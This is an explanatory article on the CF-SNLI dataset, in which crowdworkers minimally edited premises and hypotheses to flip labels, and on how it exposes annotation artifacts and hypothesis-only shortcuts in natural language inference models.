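# CF-SNLI: testing natural language inference models for shortcuts with revised premises and hypotheses

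## What is natural language inference, and which shortcuts do models learn?

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognizing textual entailment, is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A model labels each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, because anyone who accepts the premise should accept it too. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may or may not be puppies and there may or may not be a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, since dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

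The correct label is the one an ordinary reader with ordinary knowledge of the world would choose, rather than the one formal logic would require. Researchers took up the task as a test of language understanding because the judgment draws on word meanings, quantities, tense, and who "she" or "the man" refers to. Models are usually scored by accuracy, the share of pairs they label correctly. With three equally common labels, guessing yields about 33%.

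### How the Stanford corpus came about

The example about dogs comes from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which contains 570,152 sentence pairs. *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) introduced CF-SNLI, a set of pairs sampled from SNLI that people edited so that the label changed.

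About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones became the hypotheses, one per label.

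SNLI ties both sentences in a pair to a single photo, which makes clear that they describe the same scene. Earlier datasets often left this open, yet "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues showed 56,951 of the pairs to four more workers each. At least three of the five judgments agreed for 98% of these pairs, and the majority matched the original writer's label for 91%. The labels are therefore mostly sound, and SNLI's problems have other causes.

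A hypothesis in SNLI can hint at its label because the person who wrote it had that label in mind. A premise on its own reveals almost nothing about the label, because other people wrote the premises earlier for another purpose, and each premise normally appears with all three labels.

### Annotation artifacts

People who write thousands of sentences to order fall into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave the name annotation artifacts to the patterns that such habits leave in a dataset. To find them, they measured how strongly each word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

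PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

The value is positive when a word and a label occur together more often than they would if independent. The highest-ranked words for each label look much like the example in the instructions.

| Label | What the worker had to write | Example in the instructions | Habits visible in the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A caption that is definitely true | "There are animals outdoors." | General words ("animal", "instrument", "outdoors"), vague numbers ("at least", "some") |
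| Neutral | A caption that might be true | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." | Purposes and causes that the premise does not mention, added adjectives ("tall", "sad") |
| Contradiction | A caption that is definitely false | "The pets are sitting on a couch." | Negation ("nobody", "no"), activities that rule out most others ("sleeping") |

Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. Its entailed sentence changes dogs to animals and a field to the outdoors, and drops the number two. Its neutral sentence adds a purpose, catching a stick. Other habits seem to come from saving effort. Most captions describe somebody doing something, so workers could quickly contradict them by writing that the person is asleep. One SNLI premise describes a man inspecting a uniform, and its hypothesis is "The man is sleeping." The word "cat" also signals contradiction, probably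 because so many of the photos show dogs.

Some of these cues almost always predict the label within SNLI. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted word pairs in the training data and found "nobody is" 1,784 times, always with the label contradiction. "Is sleeping" had that label 86% of the time. But no single word accounts for much of the signal, which comes from many small cues combined. Even the most common of the five strongest contradiction words appears in only 3.2% of contradictory hypotheses.

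Hypothesis length is another shortcut. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words and punctuation marks are neutral, because inventing a detail adds words. Half of those with five or fewer are entailments, apparently because workers made many true captions by deleting words from the premise.

These patterns don't make any single pair wrong. A dog is an animal, and somebody asleep is not inspecting a uniform. The problem is that the patterns are unevenly distributed across the labels, and deleting the pairs that contain them does not fix it. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it would become a cue for those labels instead. They thought it better to balance the patterns across the labels.

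### Scores without the premise

The accuracy of a hypothesis-only model, a classifier that receives the hypothesis but not the premise, shows how much these habits reveal about the label. If the label depended entirely on how the two sentences relate, such a model could do no better than choosing the most common label every time, which is correct for about 34% of SNLI's test pairs.

Two groups ran the experiment at about the same time in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues reached 67.0% with fastText, a classifier that uses only single words and adjacent word pairs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reported 69.0% with a bidirectional long short-term memory network (Bi-LSTM), which processes a sentence word by word in both directions.

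Some of that 69% comes from lucky guesses. If a model could tell the label from the hypothesis for a share *k* of the pairs and guessed at random among the three labels for the rest, its accuracy would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/3, so an accuracy of 69% puts *k* at a little over one half. This is only a rough estimate, because real cues usually make a label more likely without determining it, but it is a large share for a task that is supposed to require both sentences.

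The finding has held up. In December 2025 Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model from 2020, on SNLI. It scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with hypotheses alone. The hypothesis-only score is lower than that of the 2018 Bi-LSTM, which suggests that such scores depend on the model and its training. Each is best taken as a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels. A model that sees both sentences may compare them even when the hypothesis alone would reveal the label, so Román Jaimes goes too far in arguing that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably rests on spurious correlations.

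World knowledge can legitimately help a model judge some hypotheses without their premises. One of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested includes hypotheses such as the claim that a campaign was sentient, which is false whatever the premise. Their hypothesis-only model beat the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten datasets, with the largest gains where people had written the hypotheses to order. One dataset written this way was MNLI, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus of 433,000 pairs, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They collected it in much the same way as SNLI but took premises from ten kinds of text, including fiction, telephone calls and travel guides. Five of these kinds appear only in the development and test data. The hypothesis-only model still scored about 55% on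 MNLI, so more varied premises seem to weaken the artifacts without removing them.

Shortcuts also appear when language models write the hypotheses. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes NLI data made this way, on which classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did well. The capitalized word "There" indicated entailment, possibly because the models had copied it from an example in the prompt. Mechanical Turk workers seem to have picked up "animals" and "outdoors" in a similar way. Dataset builders now sometimes run a hypothesis-only check before release. For *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two language models scored between 77 and 88 on F1, which combines precision and recall, with both sentences, and between 21 and 29 with only the hypothesis.

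These results concern datasets and don't show whether a model that receives the premise still relies on artifacts in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues had some evidence on this. They divided SNLI's test set into easy pairs, which their fastText model had labelled correctly without the premise, and hard pairs, which it had mislabelled. The best of three strong NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap of nearly 21 points is consistent with a model that uses the artifacts, though the hard pairs may also be harder in other ways. The models of 2018 apparently used the premise too, since 72.7% is far too high for a model that ignores it, given that fastText scores zero on the hard pairs by construction.

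### Word overlap and the HANS test

Other shortcuts depend on both sentences. In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) took SNLI pairs with a specific word in one sentence and a more general one in the other, and swapped the two words. For example, the premise that a girl hugs her brother on a footbridge entails the hypothesis that siblings are on a bridge. If "footbridge" and "bridge" are swapped, the hypothesis no longer follows, because the bridge need not be a footbridge. One of their three models labelled 90% of the original pairs correctly, but only 32% of the swapped pairs whose correct label had changed. It often gave the same label as before the swap when the sentences looked nearly the same, and its answers also followed the label that a given word pair had most often had in training.

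The best-known shortcut of this kind is word overlap, where a model predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This rule gives the correct label for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but it also predicts entailment when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail that hypothesis. Training on MNLI does little to discourage the rule, since McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 training pairs that support it and only 261 that go against it.

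They then built a test called HANS from 30,000 sentence pairs, using templates so that word overlap, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the correct label in half of the pairs and the wrong one in the other half. One of the four models they tested was BERT, a neural network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) had trained at Google to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. This training prepares the network for many language tasks. The network is then fine-tuned, which means that training continues on labelled examples of one task, such as NLI pairs, and adjusts all of the network's weights. RoBERTa, by Liu, Ott and colleagues (*RoBERTa*, 2019), has essentially the same design but was trained for longer on about ten times as much text.

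Fine-tuned on MNLI, BERT labelled 84% of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly. On the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails, the four models mostly scored below 10%, where chance is 50%. BERT did better than the others on some constructions, but it mislabelled every pair that swaps subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"). The templates produce some stiff sentences, and Mechanical Turk workers reached only 76%. But the workers made about as many mistakes on entailed pairs as on the rest, whereas nearly all of the models' mistakes were on pairs where overlap misleads, a pattern that difficulty alone would not produce.

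*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) later used a language model to propose surface patterns that might give away the labels in MNLI. This search again found word overlap and negation, although neither had been specified in advance. The study then edited the suspicious patterns out of sentence pairs while keeping the correct label, and checked whether the model's prediction shifted. It shifted in the expected direction for nine of ten patterns with BERT and six with RoBERTa, so RoBERTa, the better-trained model, relies on fewer of these shortcuts but still uses some.

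The overall score on an ordinary test set cannot show whether a model relies on such shortcuts. SNLI's creators made sure that no caption occurs in both the training and the test set, so memorizing captions does not help a model. But the hypotheses in both sets come from the same pool of workers, who followed the same instructions and had the same habits. The word "nobody" is associated with contradiction in both sets, so on the test pairs that contain it, a model that has learned only this rule gets the same credit as a model that compares the two sentences. The highest accuracy in the table of published results on the Stanford NLP Group's page for the SNLI corpus is 93.1%, for a system built on RoBERTa, but that score doesn't show how much the system relies on shortcuts and how much on comparing the sentences. The two kinds of model can be told apart only on pairs where the rule gives the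 wrong label, such as a pair whose premise entails a hypothesis with "nobody is", and none of the 550,152 training pairs is of that kind.

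## How was CF-SNLI made?

Kaushik and colleagues gave people existing SNLI pairs and asked them to change as little as possible until a different label became correct. The edited sentences read much like SNLI's own, and nobody has to name a shortcut in advance. HANS, by contrast, contains pairs on which one shortcut fails, so McCoy and colleagues had to know which shortcut they were looking for, and its templates produce stiff sentences. Kaushik and colleagues presented their method in 2020 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, together with a second dataset made in much the same way, by turning positive film reviews from the website IMDb negative and negative ones positive.

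The edits are counterfactual. An editor asks what would have to be different about the two sentences for another label to be right. If the editor changes only what the new label requires, the changed words matter to the label. The unchanged words, including any cues, then occur with more than one label.

### Sampling and editing

Kaushik and colleagues drew 1,750 pairs at random from SNLI's training set, 250 from its validation set and 500 from its test set, with the three labels equally common. Because they kept SNLI's division, no revised test pair is based on a pair that a model could have been trained on.

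The editors, like SNLI's writers, came from Mechanical Turk. They had to live in the United States, have completed at least 500 tasks on the platform, and have had more than 97% of their work approved. Pilot rounds were used to set the pay and improve the instructions.

Workers edited each sampled pair in two separate tasks, changing only the hypothesis in one and only the premise in the other. Each task required two edits, one for each label the pair did not already have, so every original pair should have four revisions. The edited premises make up the revised-premise set (RP), and the edited hypotheses make up the revised-hypothesis set (RH).

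The instructions called the premise "Sentence 1" and the hypothesis "Sentence 2", and explained that if Sentence 1 is true, Sentence 2 must be definitely true, definitely false, or possibly true. Each worker saw the pair with its current label and the two target labels in red, and had to make "a small number of changes" so that the new sentence was coherent and the target label fitted. Workers were also told not to change any part of the sentence unnecessarily.

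The three options closely match those given to SNLI's writers, but CF-SNLI's instructions don't mention a photo, so they don't specify that both sentences describe the same scene. They also include no sample edit, which at least gives editors one less thing to imitate, since SNLI's hypotheses closely follow the example about the dogs.

Premise editing is the more unusual of the two tasks, because before RP, people had not written premises with a particular label in mind.

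### One family of five pairs

A copy of the data on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, keeps each original pair next to its four revisions. Hugging Face lists this family, which begins with a contradiction:

| Set | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Two women eating soup in a restaurant. | The two women are eating spaghetti. | Contradiction |
| RH | (same as original) | The two women are eating french onion soup. | Neutral |
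| RH | (same as original) | The two women are eating a meal. | Entailment |
| RP | Two women eating in a restaurant. | (same as original) | Neutral |
| RP | Two women eating spaghetti in a restaurant. | (same as original) | Entailment |

In the released file, four of the five hypotheses begin with the typo "THe", a small sign that the editors modified the existing sentence rather than writing a new one.

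The family also shows why editors change premises and hypotheses in opposite ways, since the premise provides the evidence for what the hypothesis claims. Deleting "soup" from the premise removes the evidence against spaghetti, so the hypothesis could be true or false. Adding detail to the hypothesis also leaves its truth undecided, because "french onion soup" claims more than the premise supports. To reach entailment, the premise editor added the missing evidence ("spaghetti") and the hypothesis editor weakened the claim ("a meal").

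SNLI's writers often produced a contradiction by describing something else altogether, and the less the two sentences had in common, the larger the edits had to be. In one original pair on Hugging Face, the premise describes construction workers cutting a concrete road and the hypothesis describes a man sipping coffee at his desk. No small change can make the hypothesis follow from the premise, so the hypothesis editor replaced the hypothesis with "The men are working on concrete", and the premise editor replaced the premise with one about a man at his desk with a cup of coffee.

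When a small edit is possible, there is usually more than one. Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two editors and measured the overlap between their changes by dividing the number of places both had edited by the number either had edited. The overlap was 25.5% on average, and only 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks. They give no such figure for the sentence pairs, which are shorter still, but an editor could equally have changed the spaghetti to pizza. A revision is one person's choice among several valid edits, and the words it leaves unchanged may also matter to the label.

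### Checking the labels

A different group of workers then checked the revisions. For each pair, three of them judged whether the new label was accurate. Kaushik and colleagues call this a majority vote, but the researchers accepted or rejected a pair based on the votes only when all three workers agreed. Otherwise, the researchers examined the pair themselves.

SNLI's validation was stricter in one respect. Its extra workers each chose a label themselves, whereas CF-SNLI's workers only approved or rejected a proposed label, which probably made borderline pairs more likely to pass. Kaushik and colleagues do not report the share of pairs on which the three workers disagreed. Some of the labels that passed are open to doubt.

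The check also covered only the label. For the sentence pairs, Kaushik and colleagues describe an instruction to avoid unnecessary changes but no check for them. *CREST* (2023), which introduces a method for generating counterfactual text, says the creators of the revised data ensured that it contains no unnecessary modifications, which is too strong a claim for the sentence pairs.

A family stayed in the dataset only if all four of its revisions were valid, so one bad revision removed all five pairs in the family. This reduced the dataset from 2,500 families to 2,266, a loss of about 9%. If revisions failed independently, a failure rate of only 2.4% would be enough to cause a loss of that size, because a family would stay with probability (1 − 0.024)⁴, or about 0.91.

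That loss was 4.8% of the training families but exactly 20% of both the validation and test families. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The two smaller sets have round totals, 200 and 400, so the researchers may also have trimmed them, though they do not mention doing so.

### How the sizes fit together

Each family contributes one original pair, two pairs to RP and two to RH, so most of the totals follow from the number of families. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to train models on such data, lists the counts with and without the originals.

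| | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs sampled from SNLI | 1,750 | 250 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Families kept, with one original pair each | 1,666 | 200 | 400 | 2,266 |
| RP | 3,332 | 400 | 800 | 4,532 |
| RH | 3,332 | 400 | 800 | 4,532 |
| RP and RH together | 6,664 | 800 | 1,600 | 9,064 |
| RP, RH and the originals | 8,330 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 11,330 |

The labels are close to balanced. An original entailment yields one neutral pair and one contradiction in each half, and the other two labels follow the same pattern, so if the original labels are balanced, the revised labels are too. In the test data, the most common label makes up 34.6% of both RP and RH.

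CF-SNLI is small beside its parent. Its 8,330 training pairs, originals included, amount to about 1.5% of SNLI's 550,152.

### Pay, time and cost

Kaushik and colleagues paid workers $0.65 for each revision and $0.15 for each verification. In the pilot rounds, workers took about four minutes to revise a sentence, which works out to about $9.75 an hour. The federal minimum wage was $7.25, and the researchers timed the tasks to make sure everyone earned more than that.

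The study, which also covered film reviews, cost $10,778.14 in total. It involved 713 workers, 518 of whom made edits that appear in the final datasets.

At the published rates, four edits for each of 2,500 sentence pairs cost $6,500, and two edits for each of about 2,500 film reviews cost $3,250. That leaves roughly $1,030 for verifying the sentence pairs, since the researchers inspected the film reviews themselves. At $0.15 each, that covers fewer than 7,000 payments, but three workers checking 10,000 revised pairs make 30,000 judgments. Each payment therefore probably covered about four pairs, perhaps a whole family. On these assumptions, CF-SNLI cost about $7,500, or 83 cents for each revised pair that survived, excluding platform fees and the pilots.

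Four minutes is a long time to spend changing a word or two. Researchers who wrote similar edits themselves, for test collections called contrast sets, mostly needed one to three minutes per example, as Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) point out in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*.

### What the editors changed

Kaushik and colleagues read through the edits and picked out seven recurring kinds for each sentence. For hypotheses, they give examples like these:

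| Kind of edit | Relevant part of the premise | Change to the hypothesis | Change of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or removing an action | A woman washes dishes by a river | "washes dishes in the river while camping" loses "while camping" | Neutral to entailment |
| Substituting an entity | Students are in a lecture hall | "indoors" becomes "on the soccer field" | Entailment to contradiction |
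| Adding details to an entity | A man with glasses | "has no glasses" becomes "wears bifocals" | Contradiction to neutral |
| Inserting a relationship | A woman speaks to another woman | "another woman" becomes "a family member" | Entailment to neutral |
| Changing a number | A lady with a baby and four other children | "three children" becomes "many children" | Contradiction to entailment |
| Using or removing negation | A man with glasses | "has no glasses" becomes "wears glasses" | Contradiction to entailment |
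| Making the hypothesis unrelated | A female athlete runs on the street | "is sitting on a white couch" becomes "owns a white couch" | Contradiction to neutral |

The last kind works because a person can own a couch while running down a street. The editor kept almost every word but replaced an action that rules out running with a possession, which removed the conflict.

For premises, most of the categories describe what happens to the evidence:

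| Kind of edit | Hypothesis | Change to the premise | Change of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing direct evidence | The man was walking to meet a friend | "walking" becomes "walking away from his friend" | Neutral to contradiction |
| Introducing indirect evidence | He is fishing | A man standing on a river bank now has "only a camera" | Neutral to contradiction |
| Substituting an entity | A man is outside | "in front of a grill" becomes "in front of a chair" | Entailment to neutral |
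| Changing a number | A tall person on a bike | A cycling competition becomes one "for people above 7 ft" | Neutral to entailment |
| Reducing evidence | A girl with a tennis ball in her pocket | The ball is no longer "in her left pocket" | Entailment to neutral |
| Using an abstraction | There is an elderly woman in a crowd | "elderly woman" becomes "elderly person" | Entailment to neutral |
| Substituting evidence | A woman uses a tool | "cutting something with scissors" becomes "reading something about scissors" | Entailment to contradiction |

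Several of these edits require some inference from the reader. The man with only a camera has no fishing rod, so he cannot be fishing, but no word in the premise is the opposite of a word in the hypothesis. The grill supports "outside" only if the reader assumes that people grill outdoors. In the scissors example, the edited premise still contains the name of a tool, so a model that relies only on the link between "scissors" and "tool" would probably keep its old answer.

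The categories overlap, and Kaushik and colleagues do not count how often each occurs. Joshi and He later used rules to sort the edits into six types and counted the edits of each type in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021).

### Which words came and went

Kaushik and colleagues also list the ten words that editors most often inserted and removed for each change of label. These are raw counts, which don't correct for overall frequency as pointwise mutual information does, so words that are common in photo captions dominate both lists. "Man" and "woman" are among the most common insertions and removals. The other frequent removals are mostly colours ("black", "blue", "red", "white"), postures ("standing", "sitting") and "young", and the lists of removals barely differ from one change of label to another.

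The insertions vary more. In edited hypotheses, "no" is among the ten most frequently inserted words for both label changes that end in contradiction and for none of the other four. "Old" is in the top ten for both changes that end in neutral, and "tall" for one of them. SNLI's original hypotheses have the same artifacts, so people who edit a hypothesis to fit a label seem to share some habits with people who write one from scratch.

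Edited premises show a different pattern. When editors turned a contradiction into an entailment, "sleeping" was among the words they inserted most, probably because SNLI's writers had often contradicted a caption by claiming that somebody was asleep. With that hypothesis fixed, the simplest way to make it true is to change the premise so that the person is sleeping. When editors turned an entailment into a neutral pair, they inserted vague words, including "person", "something" and "vehicle", to make a detail that the hypothesis depends on less specific. In one family on Hugging Face, the premise's "motorbikes" become "motor vehicles", which leaves open whether the two men have motorbikes.

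The rewriting might have given the revised sentences a recognizable style, and a model could then learn to treat them as a separate kind of text. To test this, Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original pairs from revised ones. RP and RH each contain two revised pairs for every original, so always answering "revised" is correct 66.7% of the time. BERT scored 64.8% on RP, slightly below that baseline, and 69.7% on RH, slightly above it. On the film reviews, where the baseline is 50%, BERT scored 77.3%. The revised sentence pairs were therefore much harder for BERT to tell from the originals than the revised reviews were.

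### The names of the dataset

Kaushik and colleagues named the two halves RP and RH but gave the whole set no short name. Later researchers have given it several, many of which contain CAD, for "counterfactually augmented data".

| Name | Where it occurs |
|---|---|
| CNLI | Huang and colleagues |
| SNLI CAD, NLI CAD | Joshi and He |
| Revised SNLI, rSNLI | *CREST* |
| snli-cf-kaushik | Hugging Face |

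The dataset is also commonly called Human-CAD, which distinguishes its human edits from machine-made ones. *AutoCAD* (2022) and *DISCO* (2022), both about generating such edits automatically, use this name. *CoBA* (2025) uses it for the film reviews as well. The dataset is also still used without a special name. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), a study of counterfactual examples in several languages, extends the dataset's English revisions for use with XNLI, a multilingual NLI benchmark.

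The names do not always refer to the same pairs. Huang and colleagues include the originals, which they call seed examples, in CNLI, so their training set has about 8,300 pairs. Without the originals, it has 6,664. In Qiu and colleagues' tables, "CAD" includes the originals and "Revised" leaves them out.

Hugging Face's *snli cf kaushik* is a processed version of the files that the creators released on GitHub. It marks each pair as original or counterfactual but not as RP or RH, and it numbers the four revisions in no fixed order. Anyone who wants separate scores for RP and RH has to compare each revision with its original to see which sentence changed.

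## Why does editing the premise expose a model that reads only the hypothesis?

A hypothesis-only model that labels 69% of ordinary SNLI pairs correctly does much worse than random guessing on pairs with edited premises. The two revised-premise (RP) pairs made from an original pair keep its hypothesis, which is the model's only input, so the model gives all three pairs the same answer although each has a different correct label.

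The *Dataset Card for Counterfactually Augmented SNLI* includes one such family. The hypothesis is "A man is prone on the street while another man stands next to him." The premise describes a bearded man talking on a phone next to someone on the street, and the editor changed only the other person's posture.

| Pair | Posture in the premise | Correct label | Model answers "entailment" | Model answers "neutral" | Model answers "contradiction" |
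|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Lying down | Entailment | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| RP | Not mentioned | Neutral | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| RP | Sitting | Contradiction | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Whatever the model answers, it is right about exactly one of the three.

### From the original score to the RP score

Suppose a hypothesis-only model is right on a share *p* of the originals. In those families it repeats the original label on both revisions, where that label is wrong by design. In the other families its answer is one of the two remaining labels. Each of these is correct for one of the two revisions, so the model gets one right and one wrong. Its accuracy on RP is therefore

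*p* · 0 + (1 − *p*) · ½ = (1 − *p*)/2

The better such a model does on the originals, the worse it does on RP. A model that got every original right would score zero on RP. Random guessing gives one third on both, so an RP score well below one third is a sign that a model is still giving the original labels.

Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM on the hypotheses of four training sets, using the same design as Poliak and colleagues. The predictions below come from the formula, and all figures are percentages.

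| Training data | Originals | RP, predicted | RP, reported | RH, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, about 500,000 pairs | 69.0 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 53.2 |
| SNLI, 8,300 pairs | 60.2 | 19.9 | 20.5 | 46.6 |
| CF-SNLI with originals, 8,300 pairs | 44.0 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 43.2 |
| RP and RH only, 6,600 pairs | 32.4 | 33.8 | 35.1 | 33.4 |

The formula only counts right answers, so it should hold exactly when the same model labels the same families. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the scores in the "Originals" column come from a different set of pairs than the 400 test originals that RP is based on. Accuracy on 400 pairs is always a multiple of 0.25%, and no such multiple rounds to 32.4%. Kaushik and colleagues also describe the 69% as a result on the SNLI test set, which is much larger.

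If so, the 400 originals are a small sample, and some random variation is normal. Running the formula backwards from the reported RP scores gives accuracies of about 69.2%, 59.0%, 48.4% and 29.8% for the four models on those 400. The largest difference from the table is 4.4 points, for the model trained on CF-SNLI with originals. The standard error of a score near 44% on 400 pairs is about 2.5 points, so a 4.4-point difference for one of four models is unremarkable.

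### Why the total is always one third

Over an original and its two RP pairs, a hypothesis-only model scores

(*p* + 2 · (1 − *p*)/2)/3 = 1/3

whatever the value of *p*. Each hypothesis occurs once with each label, and so does everything about it, including its words, its length and its typing errors. This is the balance that Gururangan and colleagues had recommended, and the editors achieved it without a list of artifacts to work from.

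RP is not balanced without the original pairs. A hypothesis with "nobody" that began as a contradiction occurs in RP only as neutral and as an entailment, so the word is now evidence against its old label. A model that had learned to avoid the label a hypothesis suggests could get half of the RP pairs right. Kaushik and colleagues write that a hypothesis-only model could at best do slightly better on RP than the 34.6% from always choosing the most common label, but the true ceiling is 50%.

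The highest score a hypothesis-only model can get depends on the number of revisions per hypothesis. Román Jaimes had a language model edit the premises of SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contained strong cues, with one revision per original. Each hypothesis in his test set therefore has two labels instead of three, and the ceiling for a hypothesis-only model is again 50%. His scored 49.3%. He compares this with the 41.7% from always predicting the most common label and concludes that the cues no longer work. But 49.3% is also close to the ceiling, which means the model predicted one of the two correct labels for nearly 99% of the hypotheses. His consistency score is more informative because it counts only the groups in which a model gets both pairs right. The hypothesis-only model necessarily scored zero, and it would also score zero on an original and its RP pairs in CF-SNLI.

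### Why RH is a weaker test of this shortcut

In RH the hypothesis changes, so a hypothesis-only model sees new words and can change its answer. The Bi-LSTM that scored 15.4% on RP scored 53.2% on RH. In the family with the bearded man, the editor who had to make the hypothesis neutral wrote that the man is talking to his wife on the phone, though the premise mentions no wife. Such invented details are a cue for neutral, and the "no" that editors often inserted is a cue for contradiction. A model can pick up both cues without seeing the premise, and nothing in the design of RH prevents a hypothesis-only model from scoring 100%.

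This model still does worse on the RH pairs than on the originals, probably because a small edit keeps most of the old wording, including any cues to the old label. The hypothesis alone reveals the label in only about 30% of the RH pairs, compared with a little over half of the originals, if the model's other correct answers are lucky guesses.

A single score for all revised pairs hides the difference between RP and RH. The model that scores 69% on the originals scores 34.3% on RP and RH together, and the other three score between 33.6% and 34.5%. The 34.3% is the average of one score far below chance and another far above it, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the hypotheses reveal nothing. The formula fixes only the RP score, so the design does not force the average to be near one third.

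RH instead exposes a model that reads only the premise. The premise stays the same across an original and its two RH pairs while the label takes all three values, so a premise-only model that is right on a share *q* of the originals is right on (1 − *q*)/2 of RH. In SNLI each premise normally appears with all three labels, so *q* and the predicted RH score are both near one third. This check matters more for models trained on RP, because its editors wrote premises to fit a label. Kaushik and colleagues report no premise-only scores, so it is unknown how well those premises alone predict the label.

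### What is left for a hypothesis-only model to learn

The revised pairs also weaken the shortcut when used for training. A hypothesis-only model scored 60.2% on the original pairs after training on 8,300 pairs from SNLI, but 44.0% after training on 8,300 pairs from CF-SNLI and its originals. Three of the five pairs in a family share a hypothesis but have three different labels, so the model gets conflicting feedback. Even a model that memorized every hypothesis would correctly label only one of those three pairs and the two pairs with revised hypotheses (60% of the family).

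But 44.0% is still about nine points higher than the score from always guessing the most common label. Kaushik and colleagues think most of this gain comes from the original pairs, because the score fell to 32.4% when they left the originals out. This explanation is doubtful because the originals and RP together contain each hypothesis once with every label, so its words don't help predict the label. Any remaining cues must come from the edited hypotheses in RH. Without the originals, RP teaches the model to associate a hypothesis's words with labels other than its original one, which counteracts the cues in RH. The score may therefore have fallen to 32.4% only because removing the originals unbalanced the training set.

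### From a hypothesis-only model to one that sees both sentences

All these scores come from classifiers that could not see the premise. Models that see the whole input rely on such cues in some datasets but not in others. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced one part of an input with the same part of a randomly chosen example and counted how often a model changed its answer. For NLI, they replaced the premise and tested only pairs that the model had labeled entailment or contradiction, since a random premise should make nearly all of these neutral. Models trained on MNLI changed between 46.9% and 81.8% of their answers, so they often kept a label that the new premise did not support. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, models changed at least 97.6% of their answers, even though the cues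 in part of the input were stronger.

Random replacement doesn't work on SNLI, though it is much cheaper than paying editors. When Elazar and colleagues checked 50 randomly combined SNLI pairs by hand, only 70% were neutral. SNLI's captions repeatedly describe the same few kinds of people, and readers tend to assume that "a man" in the premise is "the person" in the hypothesis. A premise about a man pointing at a chalkboard then contradicts a hypothesis about a person in a hat walking over rough ground. Editors who aim for a particular label avoid this problem.

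Premise edits can also target the pairs whose hypothesis gives the label away. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took 300 SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a word-counting model had labelled correctly, and edited the premises by hand to change the label. For a hypothesis-only model that was right on all the originals, *p* is 1, so the formula gives a score of zero on the edited pairs. RoBERTa, which saw both sentences, averaged about 73%, so it clearly used the premise. It did worst, at 42%, on neutral pairs that had been edited into entailments. The word-counting model also saw both sentences but scored only 16%, so access to the premise is not enough to do well on the edited pairs.

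Most models probably fall somewhere between ignoring the premise and always using it. One such model might label half of the families perfectly and the other half from the hypothesis alone, with 69% accuracy on that half's originals. It would score 84.5% on all the originals and about 58% on RP. That is far above chance, which is one third, so a model falls below chance on RP only if it relies heavily on the hypothesis.

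### Cues that need both sentences

Balancing the labels across hypotheses and across premises removes the cues that lie in one sentence. It does nothing about cues that appear only when a model combines the two. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme case to show this. They added one of three code words to each SNLI premise and one of three others to its hypothesis, so that the combination gave the label:

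| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains all three labels, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label. A model that sees both code words can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

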